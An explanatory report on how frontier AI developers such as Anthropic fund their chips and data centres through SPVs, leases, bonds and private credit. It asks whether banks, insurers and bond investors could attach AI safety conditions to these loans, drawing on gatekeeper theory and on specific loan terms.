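# Banks, insurers and bond markets as possible chokepoints for frontier AI oversight

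## How are large AI computing projects financed, and what would make finance a chokepoint?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. To do this they need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The largest developers now plan projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Much of the money therefore comes from banks, insurance companies, investment funds and bond buyers.

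Lenders at that scale attach terms. A lender normally requires the borrower to insure the building and can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks its promises. In principle, lenders could also add a safety condition, which here means any term of a loan, bond or insurance policy that depends on how a frontier developer manages the dangers of its models. Whether such a condition could change anything at Anthropic or OpenAI depends a good deal on who lends to whom and who has signed a contract with whom.

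### Five ways to pay for compute

A company can pay for a computing project from its own cash. This suits hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build data centres worldwide and have income from other businesses. A company can also raise cash by selling shares. The trade news site The Paypers reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, sought $85 billion for AI infrastructure in a 2026 share offering, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors. A company does not have to repay its shareholders, so there is no loan contract in which a lender could set conditions.

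Companies can also borrow from many investors at once by selling corporate bonds. These investors rely on the company's whole business for repayment. The money usually goes into the company's general account, so bondholders have no claim on any particular data centre. US technology companies sold $157 billion of public bonds in the first nine months of 2025, 70% more than a year earlier, according to figures in the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

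A bank construction loan, by contrast, pays for one identified site. Some of these loans are structured like project finance, in which the debt is repaid from one project's income and secured on that project's assets and contracts. Project lenders typically require continuing financial covenants. A covenant is a borrower's promise to do, or not do, something while the debt is outstanding. Other loans are structured like commercial property loans, where lenders often prefer a cash-flow sweep, which puts spare income directly towards paying down the debt. White & Case finds that the biggest data centre deals now mix the two approaches, partly to attract insurers as lenders.

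Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. It typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank construction loan. Borrowers pay the difference because these funds will commit very large sums through unusual structures. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $30 billion deal for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana. In one common structure, the hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture and the fund takes the majority. The venture owns a separate company that holds the land and servers. The hyperscaler rents them back and often pays for the building's insurance. This arrangement can keep the financing from counting as debt on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

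That separate company is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction that owns the asset and owes the debt. Leasing from an SPV is the fifth way to obtain compute, and it matters most for a developer without a hyperscaler's profits. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The newsletter compares this to a chain store that signs a lease before the shopping mall is built. The mall's builder borrows from a bank against the lease, so the store doesn't have to borrow.

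### Anthropic's chips: $34.5 billion in three layers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, using disclosures by other companies involved. Part of the debt pays for chips and the rest pays for buildings.

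The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic wanted enough of them to draw more than a gigawatt of electrical power, the industry's measure of computing capacity.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips, mounted in racks, for five years from an SPV called AI XPV Platform.
2. The SPV borrows against that commitment. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, with Blackstone, another large investment firm, and several global banks.
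3. The SPV buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If the rent stops, the racks serve as collateral.

The investors committed $34.5 billion in three tranches, which are portions of the debt repaid in a set order. Apollo holds the equity, only about $800 million, which absorbs losses before any of the tranches do, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

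| Layer | Amount | Return | Main buyers | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (senior debt) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 (senior debt) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Investors in asset-backed credit | Yes |
| B (junior debt) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors willing to rely on Anthropic and the racks | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | Whatever remains | Apollo | No |

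Broadcom's support is a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover some of the lenders' losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go to the A1 and A2 investors first. Broadcom then pays them what they are still owed, up to $29 billion.

An example with invented figures shows how losses would be divided. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The senior investors would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior investors would recover everything without Broadcom's help, and the B investors would share the remaining $2 billion. The senior investors would lose money only if the racks were nearly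 worthless, and then they would lose about $1 billion of their $30 billion.

The gap between the A2 and B rates, 2.75 percentage points or $660 million a year on $24 billion, gives some idea of what the backstop is worth. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound because it also reflects A2 investors' right to be repaid before B investors.

The $29 billion ceiling is better documented than the tranche sizes and interest rates. It appears in Broadcom's own quarterly report, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, while the other figures come from people who described the deal to reporters. Accounts of the backstop also differ. The Paypers says it covers only missed interest payments, while Epoch AI says Broadcom would also cover unpaid principal. Epoch AI's account fits the filing better, because five years' interest on $30 billion at 5.75% would come to less than $9 billion, even if none of the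 debt were repaid during that time.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The staging keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. It also matters for loan conditions, because the lenders hold money the borrower still wants for many months. However, they are not free to change their minds at each stage. Apollo (2026) announced the deal as "committed, certain capital", so at each release the lenders check whether the borrower has met terms agreed at the start.

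Investors who took part received no early access to Anthropic's accounts ahead of its planned stock market listing, The Paypers reports. Some prospective investors walked away because the money would be released in stages, which can lower their returns by leaving part of it idle.

This kind of financing has since grown. On 26 October 2026, three banks and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal in which another new SPV will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom again supports the senior portion, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). That portion is about $43.5 billion, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it took on several such deals in a short time, according to the same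 report.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly, without a bank. Under a separate chip lease, it will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (written promises to pay later) in place of cash rent. The contract, described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), sets interest at 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash.

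### The buildings: $15.2 billion for five sites

Anthropic turned to Fluidstack, a company that develops and operates data centres, for somewhere to run chips. Fluidstack then turned to firms that already controlled land and power connections. At each of five sites, a dedicated project company borrowed the construction money, and Epoch AI puts the total at about $15.2 billion.

| Site | Sponsor | Computing load | Project debt |
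| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700 billion |

At Lake Mariner, for example, TeraWulf sponsors the project companies that borrow the $3.2 billion and own the buildings, and it has promised to fund the work needed to finish the buildings. As each building opens, Fluidstack begins to pay rent under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years. That rent repays the lenders. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running it.

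Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or else make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so the lenders depend on TeraWulf during construction. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they still see real risk from possible delays and the limits on Google's promise.

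Google develops the chips, supports the leases and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, even though it also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind.

### The chain of contracts

Put end to end, the contracts run like this:

- Chips: lenders → (loan) → AI XPV Platform → (five-year lease) → Anthropic
- Buildings, as at Lake Mariner: lenders → (loan) → project company → (ten-year lease) → Fluidstack → (payments for space and services) → Anthropic

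Broadcom and Google stand beside these chains and step in only after a default.

No lender in either chain lends to Anthropic. The borrower is a company that only owns racks or a building and collects rent, and has no researchers or models of its own. It can promise its lenders to keep the equipment insured, but it can't promise that a tenant will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it unless the tenant has made the same promise in the lease. At Lake Mariner, two tenants would have to make that promise, first Fluidstack and then Anthropic. A lender could also ask Anthropic to sign an agreement with it directly, as lenders to large projects sometimes do with a party whose performance they depend on.

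### What a chokepoint is

Epoch AI studied whether a shortage of money would slow the growth of compute and concluded that it probably would not in the near term. That finding does not settle whether finance is a chokepoint, which is a service that an activity cannot easily do without and that few enough parties supply for them to set conditions. A service can be plentiful and still be a chokepoint if a handful of firms control it, and scarcity may not make it one if hundreds of firms compete to sell it.

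The second half of that definition is hard to apply because the number of suppliers depends on which role in the deal one counts. Communications Today reports that the original investors sold roughly half of the $34.5 billion to others, so the debt probably has many holders. Fewer firms can lead such a deal. Broadcom, which is not a financial firm, supports most of the debt in both SPV deals.

A chokepoint is a feature of a market. A gatekeeper is a private party at a chokepoint that can prevent another party's misconduct by withholding its service. The idea comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have stopped but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. The classic cases are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. For example, an auditor can stop a fraudulent share sale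 by refusing to sign the accounts.

Kraakman argued that the strategy succeeds only under four conditions. Direct penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper must not already have enough incentive to intervene. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Finally, the law must be able to induce the gatekeeper to act at reasonable cost.

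Auditors already know what counts as fraud, but someone would first have to define misconduct in frontier AI, and a bank is unlikely to do this. If misconduct were defined, Kraakman's conditions would give four questions to ask about any lender, insurer or investor, and the contract chain would add a fifth.

1. Would ordinary penalties already keep the developer in line? If fines and lawsuits do the work, a gatekeeper adds only expense. They may not do it where a developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it might cause and so not fully deterred by liability for it. A company worth $100 billion loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one.

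2. Would the financier act anyway, out of self-interest? Lenders care about repayment, and a safety disaster that ruined Anthropic would hurt the B investors badly. The A1 and A2 investors can look to Broadcom. That is a recipe for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Broadcom has reason to watch Anthropic more closely, but it also sells more chips when Anthropic expands. People often take lenders' indifference as proof that finance cannot help with safety. On Kraakman's reasoning it is what makes a legal duty worth considering, since a lender that already refused dangerous projects would need no law to make it do so.

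3. If the financier refuses, can the developer get what it needs elsewhere? "Elsewhere" includes all five forms of finance, foreign lenders, and suppliers such as Broadcom that will take notes in place of rent. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no. A refusal that sends the borrower to a lender charging two percentage points more has made the project dearer without stopping it, and whether that changes the developer's conduct depends on how much it can afford.

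4. Could the law get the financier to look for the danger and act on it, at a cost worth paying? Investors who committed billions without early sight of Anthropic's accounts would need a great deal more information to judge its safety work. One legal tool already exists in other industries. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that oblige firms to reserve, in their contracts, a right to inspect the companies they deal with, and to pressure or punish violators. Van Loo sees promise in this for regulators short of resources, and a danger of unaccountable private power if they design it badly. The cost also needs a comparison. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues, making gatekeepers liable is justified only if, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that is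 difficult to establish. For AI the obvious alternative is a regulator that deals with the developer itself.

5. Does the condition reach the company that trains the model? Kraakman's auditor deals with the client face to face. The lenders to Lake Mariner are three contracts away from Anthropic, the lenders against its chips are two away, and Broadcom, as holder of Anthropic's notes, is one.

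## How much do frontier developers depend on outside lenders?

A lender can set conditions only for a borrower that needs the loan. Amazon could stop borrowing and still build data centres, but a company that does little besides rent out chips probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between, and they depend on lenders mostly through loans that other companies take out.

### Hyperscalers still pay mostly from cash

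Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Together, the four companies were still covering their investment from their own income, but Amazon, Google and Meta each fell short in the latest quarter.

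Hyperscalers still borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that this would be about 8% of all bonds sold worldwide by investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

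$305 billion is about two-fifths of the roughly $730 billion in capital spending, but that is probably closer to a ceiling on the share bonds pay for than to an estimate of it. The actual share is hard to determine because a company can spend its income on chips and borrow to pay its dividend, or do the reverse, and end up in the same financial position. The Bank may also count more companies than Fitzgerald's four.

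Analysts expect the balance to shift further towards debt. Until 2024 the big technology companies were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market, according to IESE Insight. The research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence added Oracle to the four and compared forecasts for all five, as the Chinese news site 金融界 reports in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Capital spending is now forecast to exceed operating cash flow in the 2026, 2027 and 2028 financial years, and combined net debt (debt minus cash) is forecast to reach $311 billion in 2027. Still, that is roughly a quarter of one year's investment, as S&P expects the five to spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, or about $1.16 trillion a year on average.

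An analyst at the firm Arete projects a wider gap, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). The analyst expects the four largest hyperscalers to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028 and generate about $600 billion less than that in cash, so outsiders would have to fund a third of the investment. The $1.8 trillion figure already looks low, given what the companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

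All these figures leave out debt that SPVs take on for a hyperscaler's benefit. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". Under US accounting rules, a lease does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet until the building or chip goes into use. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight technology companies in mid-2026, and that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven. Only part of this is rent. Google alone reports $924 billion of purchase commitments, compared with $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have yet to start.

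### Specialist cloud companies live on debt

Specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, buy AI chips and rent them out. They have no advertising or retail business to pay for the chips, so they borrow against their customers' contracts.

CoreWeave, which sells computing capacity to Microsoft and other customers, borrowed $7.5 billion in a single deal from funds run by Blackstone and other investment firms, as Schmedders (2026) describes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the lenders are counting on renewals or new customers. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell.

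An SPV usually relies on debt even more. Lenders put up around 90% of the value of Meta's Hyperion data centre, according to an estimate that Schmedders quotes, and the project should bring in only $1.12 for each $1 it owes them. AI XPV Platform, which leases chips to Anthropic, is roughly 98% debt.

### Frontier developers borrow little and promise a lot

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It does not need a loan to pay its staff or its current computing bills.

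Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, according to Mowshowitz and to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a lower figure of $441 billion, probably because the two totals include different contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that pace, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue. The payments fall due over many years, but they are firm, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

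OpenAI needs outside money to operate. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Shareholders usually cover such losses at young companies, so the deficit is better evidence that OpenAI needs investors than that it needs lenders. Google DeepMind needs neither, because Alphabet pays for its compute.

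Lenders also reach Anthropic and OpenAI indirectly, through cloud companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have $2.5 trillion of signed contracts for future work, and S&P attributes 40% of that to Anthropic and OpenAI. When one of these companies sells bonds to build a data centre, it may well be building for a developer that could not borrow as cheaply. Bondholders lend on the strength of the cloud company's whole business and may never consider who will train what in the data centre.

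### The credit market tightened in 2026

Banks felt the strain first. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months in spring 2026 trying to spread a $38 billion loan package among other investors. The loans were for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin tied to Oracle, and some banks reportedly tried to sell their portions at a discount.

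Banks set internal limits on their exposure to any one borrower or industry, so an old loan leaves less room for a new one until they sell it to someone else. They can also make room through a significant risk transfer, in which an insurer or fund takes on part of the default risk for a fee while the loan stays on the bank's books. The developers of the Oracle sites already had their loans, so at that point the shortage affected the banks rather than the developers.

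By October it was the borrowers' problem too. Reporters interviewed more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others working on data centre deals, who agreed that raising money had become noticeably harder within a few months. Their account appears in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), along with these borrowing costs:

| Borrower or debt | Yield in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Investment-grade technology companies, on average | About 6%, up 1.4 percentage points in a year |
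| Highest-rated data centre bonds | Nearly 7%, up from under 5% in early 2026 |
| At least 18 data centre financings with low credit ratings | 10% or more |
| $5 billion loan to the neocloud Volta | Above 11% |

Lenders also grew wary of contract terms. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could cancel if the project ran more than three months late. Oracle had unsettled investors in September by claiming force majeure, a legal excuse for events outside a company's control, to put off payments on a delayed project in New Mexico. The investment firm KKR was avoiding remote sites that would be hard to reuse once a lease ended. A large European bank said it was near its lending limit and might need five months to sell a loan or transfer its risk. Some of the insurers that normally share this risk said in a survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson that they were also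 at or near their limits.

These lenders were already doing what a gatekeeper does: they asked hard questions and sometimes refused. What they asked about was repayment.

The bond manager Pimco bought about $28 billion of debt tied to Meta and Oracle data centres and had sold roughly half of it by late October. Schmedders notes that bond prices then fell as companies issued huge amounts of new debt. On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

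### Why money may not run out

Epoch AI made the contrary case in August 2026, before the autumn tightening. Investors had committed much of the money for Anthropic's programme early in the year, before the company's annualised revenue grew about fivefold, to more than $47 billion by May. Epoch AI reasons that investors who were willing to lend against the smaller company's promises should lend more against the larger one's. They even bought the junior chip debt, which Broadcom does not support.

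The argument also depends on such deals being repeated. A first deal produces standard contracts, a market price and, in time, a record of payments, which help investors judge the next one. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone present their chip financing as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, whose intended users include OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

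The events of October mostly fit this view. Anthropic's $63 billion Broadcom-backed chip deal came in the same week that bankers complained that the market was near its limits, and large technology companies also raised tens of billions of dollars that week. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, wrote on 6 November that euro area investors had absorbed hyperscalers' bonds smoothly, though the companies now paid more to borrow. Borrowing had become more expensive for everyone, but it was mainly borrowers without a strong company behind them who had trouble raising money.

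That relies heavily on the strong companies. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, suggested that it may soon be difficult to find investors who want more debt that depends on the same few companies. The cost of insuring Broadcom's own debt against default rose sharply in October. Epoch AI's conclusion looks sound for the next round or two of deals that Broadcom or Google will support. It is weaker for 2028, when the sums will be larger and investors may already hold as much Broadcom risk as they want.

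### What could replace a lender that refuses?

Anthropic could now pay for its known projects with its own cash. It holds $131 billion, and the chip debt, the loans for the five data centres and the $63 billion October deal total about $113 billion. Paying for them would use up most of its cash, and its commitments are several times larger. Its cash could get it through one round of refusals from lenders but would not pay for its whole plan.

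A company that investors admire can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May valued it at $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The company sold less than 7% of itself and raised nearly twice as much as in its first chip financing. Buyers in the planned stock market listing will have little power to attach conditions, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company run by the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Hyperscalers can sell shares too. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October, with a $60 billion plan behind it, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

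But selling shares tends to get harder when borrowing does. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November. That autumn, as loans became expensive, three smaller AI infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale, ran into trouble with actual or planned listings.

**Suppliers.** Broadcom has agreed to take Anthropic's notes instead of rent, which makes it a substitute for outside lenders. Its backstop is meant only to reassure those lenders. The European Central Bank found that chipmakers often finance their customers' purchases. If lenders refused Anthropic over safety, Broadcom would have a strong commercial reason to fill the gap.

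**Sovereign funds.** In August 2026 Anthropic announced a venture called Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Theseus will develop data centres, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic on long contracts. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the venture and provide most of the equity for each project, according to Macquarie (2026).

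Equity is usually the smaller part of a data centre's funding. If Theseus borrowed in the same proportion as Hyperion, it would borrow $9 billion for every $1 billion of equity. Its owners could borrow less, but they would tie up far more of their own money for the same number of buildings. A fund like GIC can therefore partly replace lenders, and its investment often helps attract them.

Private credit funds are the obvious place to go after a bank refuses, and they already hold much of the debt behind data centre leases. But they are not fully independent of banks, which try to sell them loans and pass risk to them, and insurers take part in both markets. In October the funds were becoming choosier for many of the same reasons as banks. A borrower can expect a fund to lend at a higher rate if the bank refused only because it had reached its limit, but the fund may share any doubts the bank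 had about the project itself.

**State finance.** China's largest banks belong to the state, so its government can direct credit to data centres whatever private lenders elsewhere decide. This does little to help American developers, but it means that a refusal by Western lenders would mainly affect companies outside China. Those companies could use this to argue against any lending condition that slows them down.

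### A refusal stops new capacity

A lender that declines a loan has no control over chips that someone else has already paid for. Those chips can keep running as long as their operator pays for the space and electricity. If every bank in New York refused to lend to Anthropic tomorrow, the company could still train its next model on the chips it has and release that model on schedule.

If lenders refused to finance a data centre, the developer's computing capacity would be affected only after a delay. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will begin to lease its Louisiana data centre in 2029, so lenders who turned that project down in 2025 would have reduced Meta's capacity about four years later. This makes refusal a poor response to an urgent danger. It could still matter over several years, because developers plan for rapid growth and chips wear out or become outdated. Google depreciates its servers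 over six years. If a developer planned to double its compute every year but could not fund one year's new projects, it would finish that year with half the compute it had planned, unless its own cash or a supplier made up the difference.

Refinancing is a partial exception. If a neocloud's loan falls due and no one will refinance it, the neocloud can lose chips that are already in use. Its lenders would want to sell the chips or find another tenant for them, since idle chips earn nothing. The chips would probably be running again before long, though one company might have lost its compute.

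### Where lenders are hardest to replace

Project companies and neoclouds have the fewest alternatives to outside lenders. A project company financed 90% by debt cannot exist without them, and a neocloud that already pays 11% interest has little room to pay more. The neocloud would probably also struggle to sell shares when loans are scarce. Suppliers might rescue some neoclouds, as Nvidia has promised to do for part of CoreWeave's business, but they would choose which ones.

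OpenAI would find it harder than Anthropic to replace outside money, because OpenAI's income did not cover its costs in 2025. But much of that money can come from shareholders, or indirectly from cloud companies that build on its behalf. Anthropic could do without any single lender and, at current spending, perhaps without all of them for a year or so. It could not meet $800 billion of commitments without lenders unless its revenue kept growing very fast. Hyperscalers are the only group that could clearly do without lenders altogether, though they would have to build more slowly.

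All of this assumes that many lenders refuse at once. If only one bank refused, most of these companies would lose some time and perhaps pay a higher interest rate. Lenders acting together would have the most influence over project companies and neoclouds, which mostly rent out compute and leave training frontier models to their tenants.

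## Could a lender attach safety conditions to a data centre loan?

A lender can attach almost any lawful condition that the borrower will accept. Data centre lenders already control when the borrower receives the money, what insurance it buys and which of its contracts it may change. They could use the same controls for AI safety. But the borrower is usually a company that owns equipment, and its tenant makes the safety decisions.

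CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), published with some names and figures blacked out, sets the terms of a $3.1 billion data centre loan to a special purpose vehicle that buys chips and rents them out under two customer contracts. Its clauses on the borrower's promises, the release of money and default contain no AI safety term. Most data centre loans are private, so another lender may have asked for such a term, but the practice is unlikely to be common. The law firm Goulston & Storrs suggested several AI clauses for loan contracts in National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), but did not expect them to become standard soon.

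### What lenders check before they sign

Before committing money, lenders investigate a project in a process called due diligence. They look most closely at whether the site will have enough electricity, according to the Loan Market Association's guide *Infrastructure Insights* (2026). They also check the builder's record and whether the customers can pay. ProSight's checklist for bankers, *What Lenders Need To Underwrite in AI Data Centers*, adds water supply, the cost of replacing outdated equipment, and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity overlaps with AI safety because an intruder could steal a model.

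Lenders ask what the tenant will do with its chips because they are concerned about the building's value if the tenant leaves. The LMA notes that they are less sure of long-term demand for sites that train models than for sites that run finished models for users, because training sites are often harder to convert to another purpose.

In 2026 US banks added community opposition to these checks. *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (Reuters, in Idaho Business Review, 2026) reports that a senior Bank of America banker counts local support as part of a project's readiness, alongside permits. Other bankers said they were leaning towards states that welcome data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, local opponents fought at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By July the United States had more than 500 local bans, according to Stan's *AI's real bottleneck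 is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (2026). New York State also paused environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year.

Opposition to data centres has had a modest effect on lending so far. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reports that in August it was changing how the biggest banks managed risk but was not slowing them down. By late October lenders had become more selective, and *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) gives opposition as one reason among several. Bank of America is still advising on a $16 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which is going ahead despite residents' objections.

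Some lenders have made permits a condition of funding. The data centre operator CyrusOne can spend part of its $9.7 billion credit facility on new construction only once it has every permit and lease in place. This protects the lenders if a town refuses a permit, without requiring them to decide whether the town is right.

AI safety could enter due diligence in the same way. A lender might ask whether a regulator could halt the tenant's work, and then whether the tenant's model testing makes that more or less likely. Goulston & Storrs already advise lenders to find out how a borrower trains and maintains its models. These questions take little effort to ask, but the answers cover only the tenant's practices at the time, and the tenant can change its testing a month after the loan closes.

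Lenders usually hire a technical adviser to review the design and, during construction, to confirm that the builder has finished the work it wants to be paid for. They could hire a second adviser to examine model testing, since an expert on cooling and power supply would not be qualified to do so. The AI developer would then have to open confidential records to someone working for its landlord's bank.

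### What the borrower promises

At signing, the borrower makes representations, which are statements of fact that the lenders rely on. CoreWeave's SPV states, among other things, that it complies with sanctions and has the required insurance, and it repeats its representations each time it draws money. In a safety version, the borrower might state that its tenant has a published safety policy and has followed it for every model it has released. Goulston & Storrs suggest a related statement, that the borrower knows of no misuse of its models. An SPV that knew nothing about its tenant's models could truthfully say this about them.

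A draw condition is a requirement that the borrower must meet before the lender releases the next part of a loan. CoreWeave's SPV can draw money for most equipment only after the chips have arrived and the relevant data hall has power. No breach of the loan may be outstanding. For some draws, the SPV must also produce written confirmation from the customer, which can be an email, that the customer has accepted the chips. Since the lenders already require a document from the customer before releasing this money, they could ask the customer for a safety report at the same time.

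Draw conditions stop working once the borrower has drawn the full loan. CoreWeave signed its loan on 15 May 2026 and had until 30 September to draw it, so the lenders could withhold money for at most four and a half months. A lender that refuses to pay without identifying an unmet condition becomes a "Defaulting Lender", so a bank that wants the right to stop a draw over safety has to negotiate it before signing.

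Covenants last for the life of the loan. CoreWeave's SPV must earn at least 1.35 times its debt payments, follow data protection law and stick to renting out chips. It must also obey laws passed after the loan was signed. If a government began to license data centres that train frontier models, lenders could use this clause to enforce the licensing requirement without changing the loan agreement. The clause would give them much less power if the law placed its duties on the developer, because a violation by the developer would not mean the SPV had broken the law.

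Many of these covenants apply only where a breach would have a "Material Adverse Effect", defined as serious harm to the SPV's business, its ability to pay or the lenders' rights. Harm to the public does not count by itself. A safety covenant with the same qualification would be close to useless, because if a tenant released a model that helped someone make a weapon, the SPV would be in breach only if its own business suffered.

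A covenant can also change the interest rate. The rate on data centre operator Aligned's $1 billion of credit falls if the company meets targets that include workplace safety, and stays the same or rises if it misses them, according to Building Design+Construction's *Data center provider Aligned links new financing sustainability performance*. Mayer Brown's *Data Center Projects in Asia* (2025) describes other loans with targets for energy efficiency, carbon-free electricity or water. Lenders could tie the rate to model testing instead, but an SPV does not control its tenant's testing the way Aligned controls its own accident rate.

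Lenders also receive regular reports. CoreWeave's SPV reports on construction every month and on operations every quarter, and it must disclose a breach within three business days of learning about it. Goulston & Storrs suggest that borrowers also report serious model failures, regulators' inquiries and AI lawsuits. Such a reporting duty would probably be the easiest safety term to negotiate, since it places little burden on the developer and warns lenders of trouble.

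### What lenders can do after a breach

An event of default is a breach or other event that lets lenders demand early repayment or seize the collateral. Most breaches do not become one immediately. The borrower first gets a cure period, which is time to put things right, and its length depends on the breach:

| Breach or event in CoreWeave's loan | Cure period |
| --- | --- |
| Using the loan money in violation of sanctions | None |
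| Breaking the environmental covenant | 30 days |
| Giving the lenders a false statement that can be corrected | 30 days |
| Suspension of a customer contract, for any reason | 90 days to replace it |

New lending stops much sooner, because the SPV cannot draw money while any breach is outstanding, even during the cure period. It also generally cannot pay profits to its parent company, so lenders still have a mild penalty after they have paid out the whole loan.

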